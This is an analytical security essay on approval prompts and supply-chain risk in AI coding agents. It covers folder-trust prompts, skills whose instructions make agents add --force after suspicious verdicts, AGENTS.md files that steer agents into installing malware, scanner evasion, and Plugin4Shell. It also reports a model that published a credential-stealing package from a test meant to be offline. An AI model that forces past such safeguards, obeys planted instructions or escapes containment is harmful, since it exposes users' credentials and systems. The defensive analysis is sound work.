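An attacker doesn't have to explain away a warning that leaves out the most important fact. When a developer first opens a project, coding agents show a folder trust prompt, which asks whether the developer trusts the folder. Answering yes may also start programs that the project's author chose. Developers often open strangers' projects to fix a bug or try out a library, and they probably don't think of this as installing anything.

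### One keypress in four agents

Utevsky's report *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, tested the prompt in four command-line coding agents. In all four, accepting the prompt started the MCP servers that the project defined, before the model had done anything. The servers ran under the user's own account with no sandbox, so a malicious one could read passwords and the source code of other projects.

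| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it name them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Pressing Enter was therefore enough in every product. Gemini CLI gave users the most information because it listed each server by name. But the project's author chooses those names and could call a malicious server "linter", the term for a tool that checks code for mistakes.

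SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* compares Claude Code's prompt to Chrome's security warning, which it says almost everyone clicks through. Akhawe and Felt's figures don't support that claim, because Chrome users heeded most phishing warnings. Unlike Claude Code's prompt, though, a phishing warning states a danger.

### How Claude Code's question changed

Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's MCP settings could run code. It offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers switched off, or refuse. The newer prompt asks whether the project is the user's own work or "one you trust?", and a notice adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". "Here" is misleading because an MCP server can read any file the user can.

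Losing the middle choice may matter more than losing the warning, because a developer who wants help understanding a stranger's code must now either accept the project's MCP servers or do without the agent.

Claude Code does have a second prompt for approving a project's MCP servers. But a stranger who wrote the project could approve the servers in advance with a settings file inside it, and then the user never saw the prompt.

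Anthropic had fixed related flaws before. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* describes a bug that let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed it in October 2025 by making MCP servers wait for the user's answer. In January 2026, the company stopped projects from redirecting the agent's traffic to an attacker's server.

The third flaw appears in GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-33068* (19 March 2026). Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, so a project could select a mode in which the prompt never appeared. According to a blog post by Blake Crosley, Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code decide whether to show the prompt before it reads the mode from those settings. Utevsky lists the fix as blocking the setting, but he also describes a red warning that appears when a project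 requests this mode, so projects can evidently still request it.

### Consent to the whole folder

Anthropic's security team reviewed Utevsky's report and declined it as outside its threat model. The team considers the trust prompt the boundary for a project's entire configuration, and holds that anyone who accepts the prompt has consented to everything in that configuration. The October flaw crossed that boundary because code ran before the user answered, whereas in TrustFall the code ran afterwards, as Anthropic intended.

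Good arguments support this position. A developer who trusts a project will usually build it and run its tests, and both steps run the author's code under the developer's account, so a malicious author hardly needs an MCP server. A single question is also less tiring than separate ones about hooks, servers and settings.

The case is weaker for someone who opens a project in an agent to find out whether to trust it. Attackers already exploit people who have to decide too early. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign, documented by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran a task that the project defined. Job applicants who have just received a coding exercise have a strong reason to accept the trust prompt, even though they know little about the project.

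Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary where it likes, but he objects that users don't know what they are agreeing to. He argues that a reasonable person takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code in it, not letting a program read everything outside it.

He also points to the red warning that appears when a project requests the mode that lets Claude's built-in tools run without asking the user. The warning's preselected answer is "No, exit". A project that approves its own MCP servers triggers no such warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them.

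That may explain the design, but it doesn't help a user who sees a strong warning in one case and no warning in the other. Utevsky slightly overstates the risk when he calls the MCP setting strictly more dangerous, since by his own account both can access everything the user can. The difference is that an MCP server runs immediately, while the built-in tools do nothing until the model calls them, which it may refuse to do.

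Anthropic's safety advice also supports Utevsky. Anthropic encourages people to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust, and it doesn't audit any servers for security. Users can't follow that advice if they don't know a project contains a server.

Utevsky considers it obvious that users aren't making an informed decision, though he didn't test either wording on users. If developers pay as little attention as the Android users did, restoring the old warning might help only a minority, but without it even careful developers can't take the missing information into account.

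He proposes that Claude Code ignore approvals that come from inside a project. It would ask about MCP servers in a separate prompt, with "no" preselected, and require a yes for each new server. The drawback is that when a team shares servers through its projects, each member would have to approve them once.

Companies can switch off project approvals for all their developers. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, says he hasn't often seen them do it.

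### What has changed since May

Anthropic has placed tighter limits on what a project can do before the user answers the trust prompt, but apparently not on what accepting the prompt authorises. As of November 2026, Anthropic's MCP guide states that a cloned repository can't approve its own servers, but the underlying rule applies only to folders the user hasn't trusted. Once the user accepts the prompt, the project's approval of its own servers seems to count again, which is the situation Utevsky described.

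The guide records one improvement. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code could accept server approvals from a local settings file in a folder the user had never trusted, as long as git wasn't tracking the file. It now waits for the trust prompt. Similarly, if a repository supplies permissions that let tools run without asking, they have no effect until the user trusts the folder.

In August, Datadog Security Labs found another way for a trusted project to run code in Claude Code before the user typed anything. Claude Code runs git automatically at startup, and a project setting could make it run a program from the project's folder instead. On 9 November, Anthropic (2026) changed how Claude Code finds such programs on Windows to skip locations like this. The release note doesn't mention Macs or Linux.

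Gemini CLI still lists a project's servers the first time someone opens the folder. The developers of Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI don't appear to have announced any change to their prompts.

### The consent gap

A prompt can describe a plugin accurately at install time and still leave out most of what the user is allowing. Li and colleagues call this the consent gap. They use *A* for all the actions an agent can take and *D* for the actions a skill declares. The user approves *D*, perhaps after reading the skill's files, but the installation grants *A*. The gap is every action in *A* that isn't in *D*.

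Suppose Ruben installs a skill that adds high tide times to his calendar. *D* covers reading a web page and editing the calendar. *A* also includes reading his mail, deleting his files and running shell commands, because his agent can do those things too.

Three features of the approval make the gap worse. It lasts across sessions, it covers both reversible and irreversible actions, and it still applies after the skill changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to a particular version. For example, the approval Ruben gave his calendar skill in March still applies if the skill's author rewrites the instructions in June.

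In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the gap with a skill they presented as a GIF converter. The skill downloaded and ran real ransomware while returning a harmless result to the agent. Someone who wanted to convert a GIF had no reason to expect that their approval covered downloading programs.

Li and colleagues describe the later actions as needing no further confirmation, but many agents still ask before they run a command unless the user has turned those prompts off. Changes to a skill also reach Ruben only when he updates it, unless the skill fetches its instructions from a website.

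Folder trust has the same weakness when a project changes after approval. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Gemini CLI doesn't ask again when the MCP settings of a trusted project change. A developer might read the list of servers carefully, approve it, and download a colleague's changes a month later. If an attacker has taken over the colleague's account, those changes can add a server, which Gemini CLI will start the next time the developer opens the project.

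Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already computes a fingerprint of a project's configuration. Mindgard suggests using it to cancel the old approval when the configuration changes. Crosley cites direnv, which loads settings for each folder, as a program that does ask for approval of every new or changed file.

Some harm comes from an action the user expected. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes a plugin from an unofficial marketplace whose skill manages a project's dependencies. When a developer asks for a common Python library, the skill has the agent fetch a doctored copy from the attacker's source. The library works normally, so nothing looks wrong, and the skill stays active in later sessions.

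The researchers say the problem here isn't social engineering, although someone still has to persuade the developer to install the plugin. The example is useful because the plugin's description is true. The plugin does manage dependencies, and installing a library is in *D*. The developer needed to know where the library would come from, but no prompt could have shown that when they installed the plugin, because they hadn't yet asked for a library. Installing the library therefore needs its own source check.

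### Powers that skills don't declare

If authors declared everything their skills could do, an install prompt could at least show users an accurate *D*. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how far skills fall short of this. They scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August. They used a language model to read every file in each skill and infer what the skill could do.

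| Power | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Use passwords or other credentials | 13% |

The skill format has an optional field for listing tools. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could parse, 770 used it. In 457 of those (59%), the skill could do more than the list showed. The list matched what the skill could do in only 166 cases, or about one in 37 of all the parsed skills. Some of the skills without a list had nothing to declare, so leaving the field blank did no harm.

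The specification defines the field as a list of tools that the author has approved in advance, but it is also easy to misread as a limit. In at least one major agent, the field removes the prompts for those tools and leaves all the others available. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the list while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. Authors also can't use the field to declare that a skill reads passwords, which is probably what users would most want to know.

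Authors on ClawHub used the field nearly twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their lists were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Simply making the field compulsory might therefore give a marketplace more lists without making them more complete.

The scanner judged 5.4% of all listings malicious or suspicious, and it rated four in five of the skills with the greatest exposure benign. A search for malware would pass these benign skills, but an attacker who took over an author's account could still exploit their powerful capabilities. Nearly all the skills with dependencies (2,830 of 2,871) also left at least one unpinned, so their code can change even if the author does nothing.

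These figures need some caution. Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and they had no independent labels to test it against. They read 140 apparently benign skills in full and found no missed threats, but that checked only the verdicts on malice, not the lists of powers. They also left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody used. The finding that few authors declare anything is the firmest because it only requires counting, while the 59% figure depends on the model having read each skill correctly.

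### When a yes carries information

A user's approval gives an agent evidence about a plugin only if people approve bad plugins less often than good ones. If half of all requests had come from the real publisher and half from the fake one, the install rates in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' fake-publisher experiment imply that 51% of approvals through the ordinary dialog would have gone to the real publisher, barely better than chance. When people had to retype the publisher's name, the share would have been 65%.

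Claude Code's trust prompt looks the same whether a project starts a malicious server or no server at all. Developers may know something about the project from elsewhere, but the prompt gives them no added reason to refuse a malicious one.

A better prompt would have to show exactly what is about to run. A server's name isn't enough, since the author chose it. The command is better, which is why SEP-1024 requires clients to display it in full. The user also has to be able to see it. Utevsky mentions a later attack on Cursor's install dialog in which the command scrolled out of view. Since 30 October, Claude Code has not let users approve a recently blocked action that they can't read in full, even if only because their terminal window is too short.

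An approval prompt must show what the action will do. In a follow-up to TrustFall, Adversa AI describes an attack in which the user approves what looks like an ordinary file copy, but the copy changes the agent's settings.

The prompt should also explain what the program can access. Few people could tell from a command that the program can read their passwords. Pandey and colleagues sketch a profile that a marketplace could produce for each version of a skill, using an imaginary skill that uploads reports as an example. The profile lists the skill's powers, the evidence for each, and a recommendation to check whether the upload destination is authorised. A profile like this might have exposed Mira Holt's receipt-filer by showing that it sent data to her server. Pandey and colleagues haven't tested whether such profiles improve people's decisions.

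An installer could also interrupt the user only when a skill combines certain powers. In the scanned listings, 397 skills could both use credentials and send data out. If people chose skills at random, a warning for those skills alone would appear in about one install in 16, while a warning about shell access would appear in one in two.

Users need to know the source of the request as well as the source of the code. Claude Code didn't show users the most suspicious fact about Utevsky's test project, which was that the project had approved its own server. The red warning does show users when a project has tried to change its own permissions.

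A user's approval should apply only to what the user saw. Codex does this for hooks. It records a hash of each hook's definition and won't run a hook with a new or changed definition until the user has reviewed it. But the hash covers only the definition, so an attacker can still change a script that the definition refers to without triggering another review. When Datadog Security Labs tested Codex, MCP servers had no such review and started as soon as the user trusted the project.

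The prompt should preselect "no", so that pressing Enter out of habit refuses. Anyone who answers yes has then at least moved to the other option, though they may not have read anything. Refusing also has to be practical, as it was with Claude Code's old middle option, which let developers turn down the servers and keep working.

Even a prompt with all of this would be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs lists hooks, skills, editor tasks, environment settings and ordinary programs among the places where a project can hide code that runs after the user trusts it. A prompt that listed the MCP servers would have missed the substitute for git, and an empty list might have made a developer feel safer than before. Datadog advises treating trust in a project like running its setup script. A question based on that advice would be more accurate than "one you trust?", but it would be the same for every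 project, so the prompt would still need to list whatever the agent can detect. If most projects eventually include MCP servers, developers may get used to that list too.

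## Who answers the prompt when the agent or a script runs the install?

Even a prompt that lists everything it authorises doesn't help if nobody is there to read it. Companies use scripts to set up new laptops and to install software on build servers, which automatically test each change to a program. Nobody sits at a keyboard during these installs, so a prompt would wait until the job timed out. Every gate therefore needs a way to work without a person, usually an override flag.

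At a prompt, Ruben reads a warning about one repository and answers it. On the command line, his answer is the text `--force`, which he can save and share. Suppose he reads tide-table's code and then puts the install command, including the flag, in a set-up script. If a colleague copies the script and changes the address to another plugin's, OpenClaw accepts the flag for a repository that neither of them has looked at.

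A tutorial can also include the flag in its install command, and readers who copy the whole command never see the warning. An agent with shell access can add the flag itself. If its install fails with an error message that includes the flag needed to continue, adding the flag looks like the obvious fix.

### Three designs for an absent user

The strictest way to use a flag is to refuse the install without it. OpenClaw does this for plugins from arbitrary sources, and the SEP-1024 rules for MCP clients also treat no response as a refusal. A script then can't install from such a source unless someone has written the flag into it. A company can search its scripts for `--force` to find where that happened, but the installer can't determine who wrote the flag.

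Other products approve automatically. Utevsky found that Anthropic's GitHub action, which runs Claude Code on build servers, switches on a project's MCP servers without asking. OpenClaw has a full-access mode, reserved for administrators, that runs the agent's commands without OpenClaw's approval prompts. Automatic approval is reasonable on a disposable machine that holds no passwords, but much less so on a work laptop.

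The remaining option is to pause and ask a person on another device. In the notes for version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw describes approval requests that appear in the browser and on supported phones. People can also use an Apple Watch to answer requests to run commands. The first valid answer settles the request. If someone aborts the agent's run, OpenClaw clears its open requests so nobody can approve them by mistake later. Although these approvals aren't specific to installs, an operator who has turned on command approvals can catch a plugin install, because an agent with a shell installs a plugin by running a command.

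| Design | Example | If nobody answers | Where the yes comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse without a flag | OpenClaw's source warning | The install stops | Whoever or whatever writes the command |
| Approve automatically | Anthropic's GitHub action | The servers start anyway | The product's own settings |
| Hold for a person | OpenClaw's command approvals | The command doesn't run | Someone with an authorised device |

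### Two skills that added the flag

At least two skills on ClawHub automate the confirmation. One of them, clawhub-skill-install, contains a small script that installs other skills and retries when an install fails. According to ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), a scan report dated 10 March, the script always adds `--force` and keeps retrying even when the installer's output includes "flagged as suspicious". The `--force` option belongs to the registry's own `clawhub` tool, not to OpenClaw's plugin installer, but the scanner likewise treated it as a way to override safeguards.

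The scanner rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence. It found no theft of secrets and found that the skill mostly did what its author promised. It recommended trying the script by hand first, or stopping the agent from running it on its own so that the user could approve each install.

Retrying makes sense after a network fault, which may clear up in a minute, but it adds no information after a suspicious verdict, which is a reason to stop and look at the skill. The script's author seems to have treated both as obstacles to finishing the install.

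The other skill installs a service called Hirey AI. ClawHub's *Install Hirey AI on OpenClaw* (2026), an audit from 10 May, quotes the skill's instructions for an install that fails because the plugin already exists. They tell the agent to rerun the command with `--force`, and the skill's author calls the error "not a hard failure" that would need the user's attention. The audit recommends first showing the user what will change and asking for explicit approval.

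That audit is only advisory. It includes a critical alert because the installer can run commands on the user's machine, but also a note that this is expected for an installer. The skill's author had pinned both of its npm packages to exact versions, which few skill authors do.

Neither audit shows that a skill was malicious, and both skills' authors may have wanted installs to finish without interrupting anyone. But the audits show that an add-on's author can easily write the answer to a warning too. A malicious author could use the same sentence about failed installs, and an agent would have little reason to treat it differently.

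The Hirey instruction has also become riskier because OpenClaw's `--force` now also confirms arbitrary sources. An agent that still follows the instruction could confirm such a source during a repair.

An installer could at least return a separate error code when a person needs to decide something. Scripts often check only whether a command succeeded, so they may handle a refusal the same way as a broken connection. A separate code would help well-meaning authors write scripts that stop when a person needs to decide, though a malicious author could ignore it.

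### Build servers where no prompt appears

On a build server, an attacker may not need a flag. Utevsky tested a version of TrustFall, the folder-trust attack, against Anthropic's GitHub action. The action runs Claude Code through a programming interface, with no terminal to display the trust prompt. It also enables the project's MCP servers, so the attacker doesn't need the settings file that approves them in advance on a developer's machine.

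Many projects run automatic checks on a pull request (a proposed change) before anyone has accepted it. If those checks run Claude Code, a stranger can open a pull request that adds an MCP server, and the machine running the checks will start it. The server can then read any credentials the project's owners have given that machine, such as the keys for signing or publishing releases.

Utevsky demonstrated this in a test on a repository his team owned. Seconds after the job started, his collector received the build server's environment variables, including a fake secret he had planted.

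Anthropic defends the desktop version on the grounds that the user accepted the trust prompt, but nobody has accepted it on a build server. Anthropic could reply that whoever added the action to the project consented to every later run. That argument holds for a private project in which colleagues write all the changes, but in a public project, the person who added the action can't know who will propose the next change or what it will contain.

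Utevsky advises teams not to run Claude Code unattended on machines that handle untrusted pull requests, which he says eliminates the no-click attack. Teams that need unattended runs can start them after a change has passed review. He also recommends keeping production keys off these machines and having a person review any pull request that changes the project's list of MCP servers.

### A policy that some installs skipped

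OpenClaw's install policy suits unattended installs better than a prompt does, because a program can allow or block a plugin when nobody is there to answer. But the policy protects a machine only if it checks every way of installing a plugin.

For a short time in 2026, OpenClaw's plugin install wrappers, the code that other parts of the program call to start an install, could skip the policy check. OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026) records that the flaw lasted from version 2026.6.5 until the fix in 2026.6.9. It might have let someone with limited authority do more than the administrator had allowed.

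The flaw has a rating of 6.9 out of 10 in the record, based on an attacker who already has high privileges. Its effect depended on how the operator had set up OpenClaw. The timing was still poor, because the maintainers also removed the built-in scanner in June and left these decisions to operators' policies. An administrator can't rule out such a flaw by testing the policy with a single install command, because other ways of installing may behave differently.

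### Installs that begin with a document

Agents also install ordinary packages by calling npm or a similar tool directly, and OpenClaw's plugin gates don't cover those installs. The agent may take the package's name from a document it has just read. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which helps AI models navigate their websites and may include install commands.

Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that Alon Hertz and other researchers at an Israeli startup checked the names in these files across 6,214 web domains of defence contractors, big technology companies and the Fortune 500. On 120 sites, a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could have claimed that name and chosen what the company's own instructions would install.

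TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists innocent explanations for the missing names, including copying errors, renamed packages and documentation that an AI model made up.

*AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account, reports more than 237 claimable names. That can be consistent with 120 sites, because one file can contain several names. The two accounts also give different totals for the files the researchers collected, 8,565 and 8,265, and one may be a misprint.

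The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported each install. According to 三村, the first report came within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and a report from another such company came within the hour. A few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each install, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

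The packages were a test, but the installs took place on real company networks. A list of programs doesn't indicate whether a person approved the install, so the reports can't show how often the agents acted alone. The researchers separately tested five model configurations and two command-line agents. Even when the task mentioned only a vendor's name, agents sometimes found the vendor's documentation themselves and installed an unregistered package.

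The researchers also found that a third party had registered a previously unclaimed npm package name, which matched a command in the documentation of Clerk, a company that provides login services. If a machine doesn't have the right package, npm's tool for running commands can download whatever package has the command's name. The third party's package contained code that sent out details of the machine. Clerk has since corrected its documentation to name its own package. The existence of the malicious package doesn't show how many machines installed it.

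These cases would have been hard to catch with a source check, because the document was on the vendor's real website and the package's name exactly matched the one in the document. Only the owner of the name in the registry was wrong. Asking a person might not have helped much either. Hertz told an interviewer that agents treat vendors' documents "as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question the documents.

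The package's age would be a better clue. If a vendor has documented a package for a year but the package first appeared on npm this morning, an installer could refuse it without asking anyone.

In other cases, the attack is in the document itself. Coding agents look for an instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md`, in the folder where they start. Google Cloud warns that such files can steer an agent towards unsafe behaviour without containing any exploit code.

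*Markdown Is the New Executable* (Forever Security, 22 October 2026) describes a planted `AGENTS.md` file in a customer's Downloads folder that told the customer's agent to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The company's monitoring software stopped the install. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the end, presented the install as setting up tools for the user's task, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (vpnlab.io editorial team, 2026).

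Forever's researchers then tried to reproduce the attack, and their tests went further than the incident.

| | On the customer's machine | In Forever's tests |
|---|---|---|
| How the file arrived | Unknown | A web page saved it without asking |
| Which agent | The file was written for Codex | Codex and Claude Code |
| What happened | Forever blocked the install before any code ran | Codex ran the real malicious package on an isolated virtual machine |
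| How often it worked | One blocked attempt | Over 90% of attempts with Codex, about half with Claude Code |

The rate for Claude Code comes from *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026), a developer's post about Forever's results. If the rate is right, the choice of agent made a large difference, but a safeguard that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a gate.

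Forever's subtitle states that attackers are dropping these files from the web, but the incident doesn't establish that. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) more carefully separates the planted file from the tests. Forever also reports that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the company sells monitoring for agents and that nobody else has checked its figures.

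Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows `AGENTS.md` is working as designed. That seems too generous to the companies, because an agent could check for the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, as Gatekeeper does, and ask before following an instruction file that has one. This check could catch a file that a web page had saved, but it wouldn't catch one inside a cloned repository.

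### Tying the answer to a person

If an acknowledgement is supposed to show that a person agreed, it has to come through a channel the agent can't use. A phone is a good choice because the agent normally has no shell on it. OpenClaw also lets operators answer pending requests from the command line. This is convenient, but OpenClaw then has to distinguish the operator's terminal from the agent's.

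The answer also has to apply to only one request. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command, session and person that received it, while `--force` is the same for every plugin. An installer could require the flag to include a hash of the reviewed files, and Ruben's colleague would then get an error when he changed the address. But someone writing a malicious tutorial could include the correct hash, so the hash would tie the answer to the files without showing that the user had read them.

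Asking a person every time quickly becomes impractical. Suppose Ruben's company runs 40 builds a day and each one installs five plugins. That makes 200 questions a day, nearly all about plugins that somebody has already approved, and the experiments on repeated dialogs suggest that people would not read them carefully. Someone would also have to be awake to answer during night builds. If OpenClaw can't deliver the request, it promptly denies the command, which is safe but makes the job fail.

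OpenClaw 2026.8.1 added standing grants to reduce approval prompts for recurring jobs. A person approves an automation's command once, and the approvals page shows the exact command and how often the automation has used the grant. If the person withdraws the grant, OpenClaw prompts for approval again at the next run.

An approved command can later run different code. OpenClaw can recheck a script's contents before running it, but its maintainers warn that changed dependencies can still introduce new behaviour. If Ruben approved a nightly command that installs the latest version of tide-table, his approval could cover a version that its author hasn't written yet.

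For build servers, it takes less work to ask for approval when the list of plugins changes than at every install. The team keeps a list with exact commits, a named colleague reviews each change to it, and the server installs only what is on the list. If the list changes twice in a five-day week, the team reviews two changes instead of answering 1,000 prompts. The server may still need `--force`, but someone has already approved those particular files. Utevsky's suggested review of changes to MCP servers works similarly.

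Listing approved packages in advance is harder when an agent chooses its own, because it may try several unexpected libraries in an afternoon. Its operator could let it install anything on the list and send other requests to a phone. There would then be fewer prompts, and they'd be more worth reading, but they'd concern unfamiliar packages and might arrive while the operator was away from the desk. An Apple Watch can show a package's name and perhaps its age, but its screen is hardly big enough for reviewing code.

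## What happens when the trusted source serves the malicious plugin?

An operator who lets an agent install anything on an approved list sees no prompt for those plugins and depends on their source to deliver the right code. Several trusted sources failed to do that in 2026. Strangers published plugins under official names, scanners passed a skill whose author could change it afterwards, and an attacker replaced files in a marketplace's storage. Frameworks mostly warn about untrusted sources, so few of the people affected would have had a reason to stop the installation.

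### Official names on strangers' plugins

A prefix such as `@openclaw/` identifies a publisher only if the registry stops everyone else from using it. In June 2026, researchers at Manifold Security found 23 plugins on ClawHub that had names beginning with `@openclaw/` or `@clawhub/` but that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that all 23 could run code.

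ClawHub already had a rule about who could use a prefix, but its enforcement failed. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* attributes the failure to packages "already published", which suggests that ClawHub enforced the rule for new packages but never checked the old ones.

One of the plugins was called `@openclaw/security-gate`, which sounds like a safeguard from OpenClaw's own team. Others could make payments on their own or export an agent's configuration, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. ClawHub's scanner had rated six of the 23 suspicious and the rest, including `security-gate`, clean. Manifold's researchers reviewed them all and found no outright malicious code. Some owners may have used the name only to show that their plugin was for OpenClaw.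 But an owner could have gathered installs under the official name and added something harmful in a later update.

The scan verdicts helped little because the scanner checks what code does, and the problem was who owned the name. ClawHub could have found all 23 plugins by comparing each plugin's prefix with the account that published it.

OpenClaw treats ClawHub as a trusted source, so these plugins would have triggered no source warning. Under its current rules, OpenClaw wouldn't have treated them as official plugins either, because it checks how the files arrived, not what the plugin is called. The user would still have had to accept their capabilities, but someone who believed that OpenClaw's maintainers wrote `security-gate` would probably have been less suspicious of that request.

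Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June, and ClawHub had unlisted them by 19 June. Unlisting hides a plugin from new users but does not remove installed copies. ClawHub also added a process for rightful owners to ask staff to review disputed names, but this helps only after an owner has noticed the imitation. VPN Central recommends that registries reserve official prefixes in advance, which would have been easy here because the names were OpenClaw's and ClawHub's own.

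### Scans that were right on the day

Song and colleagues tested the catalogues that list MCP servers before testing whether users could spot malicious ones. They built a server disguised as a weather tool and submitted it to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. Its code contained a hidden function that was a placeholder for an attack and did nothing. The project's README, its introductory document, openly described the simulated malicious behaviour.

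All three sites listed the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". MCP.so didn't show security labels at the time.

Glama's label was correct in a sense, because the hidden function was harmless and a scanner looking for dangerous operations had nothing to find. The experiment therefore can't show that the sites would have missed real malware, but it does show that their checks took no account of a document that revealed the deception. The test was also small, covering one server on three sites in 2025, and the sites may have tightened their checks since.

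A bigger weakness is that these catalogues only link to a project's GitHub page, so its author can change the project after the site has labelled it.

AIR, a company that sells security tools for agent add-ons, exploited a similar gap in a test made public in June. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AIR put a skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram ad. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to a web address whose contents AIR could change at any time. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. AIR kept the test harmless and collected only email addresses.

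The scanners read the skill's files correctly, and those files never had to change. Pinning the skill to an exact commit would not have made a user safer, because the pin fixes the address in those files but not the content of the page at that address.

Agents often follow such outside instructions. Song and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on five models. In the most successful, which worked in 81% of attempts, the server's own code and descriptions were harmless and the instructions came from a third party's website. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the rate may be quite different for current models.

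If a scanner flagged every skill that takes instructions from a website, it would raise many false alarms, because legitimate skills often link to online documentation. Marketplaces could instead require authors to include the instructions in the skill, where a scanner can read them and a pin can keep them from changing. Authors would then have to publish an update whenever their documentation changed, which seems reasonable for a skill that can run commands.

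Attackers can also design skills to evade a particular scanner. Unit 42 reported in June 2026 that it had found skills built to pass ClawHub's scans. If attackers can run a scanner themselves, they can keep revising a skill until it passes and publish only that version. A scanner that catches 90% of known malicious skills may therefore catch far fewer of those written to evade it.

Running a package reveals more than reading its code, but running it carries its own risk. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a password-stealing package on PyPI during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a security company's scanner, where the package stole credentials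 that gave access to further systems.

### When nobody compares the files

A correct review doesn't protect users who receive different files from the ones that were reviewed. Hashes and pinned commits are meant to prevent this, but they only work if software on the user's machine checks the downloaded files against them.

Before version 2026.4.8, OpenClaw didn't always check whether packages from ClawHub had been altered, so an altered archive could install like any other, without warning the user. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw B-M3* (2026) credits a researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab with discovering the flaw.

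The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 (high) for an attacker who works over a network and needs the user to do something, and 6.9 (medium) for one who already has access to the machine. It mentions no real attack. Users had to update OpenClaw to get the fix, and no change at ClawHub could have supplied the missing check.

In September, AIR disclosed the same kind of omission in four coding agents and called the flaw Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that a repository's owner could swap a pinned plugin for malicious code without the user clicking anything.

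Trent explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that the code they received came from it. Git lets a repository's owner name its branches, and a misleading name could lead the agent to other code. The agent then reported that it had installed the pinned version. An administrator who checked the record would have found the pinned commit listed, even though the installed code was different.

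AIR built working attacks in May, reported the flaw in June and published it in September. By then, the four developers had responded differently.

| Agent | Response by the time AIR published |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft hadn't released a fix for the client |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product without a fix and pointed users to its successor, Antigravity |

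Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a plugin that people had already installed. In Claude Code, that default applies only to the official marketplace, its most trusted tier, so users of that marketplace could have received the replacement without doing anything.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes this as a flaw that no marketplace can fix, because the check was missing from the agent. Even if a marketplace had reviewed every plugin and pinned every commit correctly, its users would still have been exposed until they updated the agent. A marketplace that distributed its own archives, with no need for git on the user's machine, might have avoided the problem. But its owner would then have to store everyone else's code, and avoiding that is most of the value of a pinned catalogue.

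The flaw also makes Red Hat's complaint about missing version pins in Claude Code look more reasonable. Anyone still running a version older than 2.1.179 can request a pinned version, but the agent doesn't check that the plugin matches it.

### Tampering inside the marketplace

The Cursor editor is built on VS Code and runs its own marketplace for VS Code extensions, which it supplies from a public registry called Open VSX. In October 2026, an attacker got into the marketplace's storage, and on 29 October the marketplace served tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which connects the editor to the agent.

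Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key. Cursor had issued the key to Fireworks, an AI company that trained and ran models for Cursor, and Fireworks exposed it. The key gave access to a store of old coding sessions, a few of which still contained other people's credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker put tampered copies of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 into the cache from which the marketplace serves downloads.

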